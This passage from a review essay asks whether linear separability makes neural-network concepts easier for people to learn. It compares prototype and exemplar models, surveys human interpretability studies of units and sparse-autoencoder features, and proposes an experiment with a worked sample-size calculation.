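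In each space, Battleday and colleagues fitted prototype and exemplar models to people's choices. Their prototype models measure the distance from a photograph y to a category's average μ as

d = Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ²,

where σᵢ² is the variance assigned to dimension i. If two categories have the same variances, the boundary is linear, as it was for the nearest-average rule. If each category has its own variances, the yᵢ² terms no longer cancel and the boundary can be curved. The researchers tested prototype models of both kinds.

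The choice of space affected the fit much more than the choice of model. AlexNet and DenseNet activations predicted people's choices well, and the other three representations predicted them poorly. In every space, prototype models with adjustable variances did about as well as exemplar models. An earlier version of the paper, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), made the stronger claim that prototype models did better.

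The success of prototype models here does not establish that people use linear boundaries. One of the successful prototype models has curved boundaries. AlexNet and DenseNet had also already learned to separate the same ten categories with a linear final layer, so a linear model may perform well in those spaces because of how the networks were trained. Battleday and colleagues raise this problem, and point out that prototype models also matched exemplar models on pixels and edges, which were not designed for linear boundaries. But no model predicted people well from pixels or edges, so the match there is weak evidence.

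Their simulations suggest another reason why the two kinds of model tied. With complicated categories and few dimensions, exemplar models increasingly outperformed prototype models as the number of training items grew. With many dimensions and many training items, the two did equally well. This fits the earlier point that a flat boundary can divide items in far more ways when a space has more dimensions. A prototype model's success in a space with hundreds of dimensions is therefore poor evidence that people store prototypes.

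The participants had known what cats and ships look like since childhood, so the study shows how well various models describe familiar categories but does not measure how easily people would learn new ones.

### Naming, predicting and learning

People can understand a concept from a network in several ways, and studies often treat evidence of one as evidence of the others. It helps to keep three outcomes apart:

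- Naming: after seeing examples, a person describes the concept in words.
- Predicting: a person says whether, or where, the concept is active in a new input.
- Learning: a person sorts inputs with feedback after each answer, and the experimenter counts errors and then tests new cases.

The laboratory experiments on linear separability measured learning, but most studies of network features measure naming or predicting after people have seen a few examples. A high score in these studies may only mean that the examples reminded people of something familiar, such as traffic lights.

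*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as a property whose value for any input is a function of the machine, such as whether a particular unit is active. It proposes testing people's understanding of a concept by measuring how accurately they predict its value for new inputs. Under this definition, a person can understand a concept without having a name for it.

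The grandmasters' task does not exactly fit any of the three outcomes, because they had to choose a move rather than say whether a position was an example of a concept, and they saw no labels for the concepts. Even the researchers found naming difficult. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the enemy king, which later makes a queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues concede that what the two have in common is not immediately clear. The player who studied this concept nevertheless went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

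### Units, other directions and sparse features

Most tests of network features involve naming or predicting, and early ones usually tested single units. Many units respond to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more features than they have units. Researchers therefore began to look for directions in activation space that match single features better than units do. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. Each vector is a candidate feature.

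In an early example from 2012, Brian Murphy and his colleagues studied word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They compared dimensions found by a sparse method with dimensions found by singular value decomposition, a standard way of summarizing a table of numbers. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that the two methods predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well. But in a test of interpretability, people's precision was 92.33% with the sparse dimensions and 46.33% with those from singular value decomposition. The review also describes a 2023 study by Klindt and colleagues, in which linear combinations of units were, on average, more interpretable than single units.

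*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports a similar difference in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features from a sparse autoencoder. They found the neurons much harder to interpret because they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. Scores for 100 neurons and 100 features supported this finding, as did an automated measure of how specific the responses were. These comparisons assess how coherent a feature looks and do not show how many errors people would make in learning it.

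Linearity cannot explain any of these differences, because the studies compare linear directions with other linear directions. A single unit is a linear direction with a weight of 1 on its own coordinate and 0 on all the others, and the dimensions from singular value decomposition are linear too. People understand some of these directions much better than others, so being a linear direction is not enough to make a concept easy to understand.

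### Predicting where a feature is active

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on six vision models and tested whether people could name the features and predict their activity. For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They then either described the feature in a few words or clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected it to be active. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

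| Model | Click score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were more confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features than about those of any other model's, but these descriptions agreed least with one another, and people were worst at predicting where the features were active. Confidence is therefore poor evidence that someone understands a feature. Across the six models, click scores and agreement between descriptions were strongly correlated (r = 0.82), but this doesn't show that the same features do well on both measures. Colin and colleagues also give examples of features that people could locate but not describe well, and of the reverse.

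All the features came from the same kind of sparse autoencoder, so linearity cannot explain the differences between models either. A feature counts as active only if it is among the 38 strongest in its part of the image, so the division into active and inactive is not quite a threshold on one weighted sum. Models scored higher when their features were active in small areas and when their broad groupings of images matched people's similarity judgments. A match with finer perceptual judgments did not predict the scores. Six models are too few for firm conclusions, but the result fits the earlier argument that a network's similarities must resemble people's before they can predict what people will find easy.

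Colin and colleagues used clicks because they had found a flaw in the usual prediction test. In that test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, and then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Someone guessing should be right 50% of the time. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, presumably by working out what the unit did not respond to.

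In a 2023 study with the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Each model achieved about 57% of the possible gain over its baseline, so the two are roughly tied once baselines are taken into account. Colin and colleagues argue that this correction puts ViT-B/32 ahead because it beat its baseline by more points, but ResNet-50's higher baseline left it less room for improvement.

### What a direct test would require

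To test whether linear separability itself makes categories easier to learn, researchers would need to build LS and NLS categories in the same activation space and compare how quickly people learn them with feedback. The images should be unfamiliar, such as synthetic textures, so that people can't rely on categories they already know.

If an experimenter picks 40 images from a space with 4,096 dimensions, every division of them into two groups will almost certainly be LS, so there will be no NLS category to teach. One solution is to define the categories over a population with many more images than dimensions and to show participants new images on every trial, which also prevents them from memorizing the answers. The LS category could contain images that score high on one direction, and the NLS category could contain images that score high on both of two directions or on neither (the complement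 of XOR).

The experimenter would have to check the result with images held out from the fitting. A linear probe should sort the LS categories almost perfectly but do no better than chance on the NLS ones, while a nonlinear classifier should do equally well on both. If the network has a direction for agreement between the two original directions, the linear probe will succeed on the supposedly NLS categories, and the experimenter will have to choose another pair of directions.

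The categories would also have to match on similarity as people see it, so a separate group should rate how similar the images in each pair are. Matching the average ratings is not enough, as the six-item structures from 1981 showed. It would be better to feed the ratings into an exemplar model and choose categories that it predicts will be equally hard to learn. This will be difficult with XOR, which splits each category in two, and easier with a smooth curved boundary like Rosedahl and Ashby's.

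Rule length needs a new measure because a list of activations has no named features, such as "large" or "red", to use in a Boolean formula. Another group of people could learn the categories and write the shortest instructions that let a newcomer sort the images to a set level of accuracy. The experimenter would then choose LS and NLS categories with instructions of similar length. Otherwise, an NLS category could be easy because a single word, such as "symmetrical", happens to describe it, which could hide any effect of separability.

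The number of participants depends on the size of the effect, d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. In the final test of Levering and colleagues' replication, the difference between the LS and NLS groups was d = 0.45. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the number of people needed in each group is

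n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.45² = 15.68 ÷ 0.2025 ≈ 77.4,

or 78 after rounding up. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power.

This may be too optimistic, because rule length or close resemblances may have produced some of the 2020 difference, and the new experiment would hold both constant. If the remaining effect were half as large, detecting it would take about 310 people a group. A non-significant result also would not show that separability has no effect. Showing that any difference is smaller than 0.45 in either direction, with 80% power if there is truly none, would take about 85 people a group.

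With only one LS pair and one NLS pair, a difference between them might come from an accidental property of the images, and testing more people would not rule this out. The experiment would need many pairs of each kind, preferably from several networks. At the end, participants could describe each category and predict the network's response to new images, so that the same people provided evidence on learning, naming and predicting.

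No published study appears to have done all this. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching* (2024) shares part of the design. In its experiment, 480 people saw a grid of blank cells or dinosaur pictures. A simulated teacher labelled some of the cells, and people had to work out the categories of the others. The experiment varied how closely the teacher's representation matched the students', and whether the categories formed columns or blocks. But the categories came from positions on the grid, not from a network's activations, and people worked from a set of labels instead of learning through feedback.

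Conaway and Kurtz's 2015 experiment is closer in design, because it varied separability while holding the distances between items constant. Researchers could adapt it by taking the items from a plane in a network's activation space, provided people's similarity ratings confirmed that the distances still matched.
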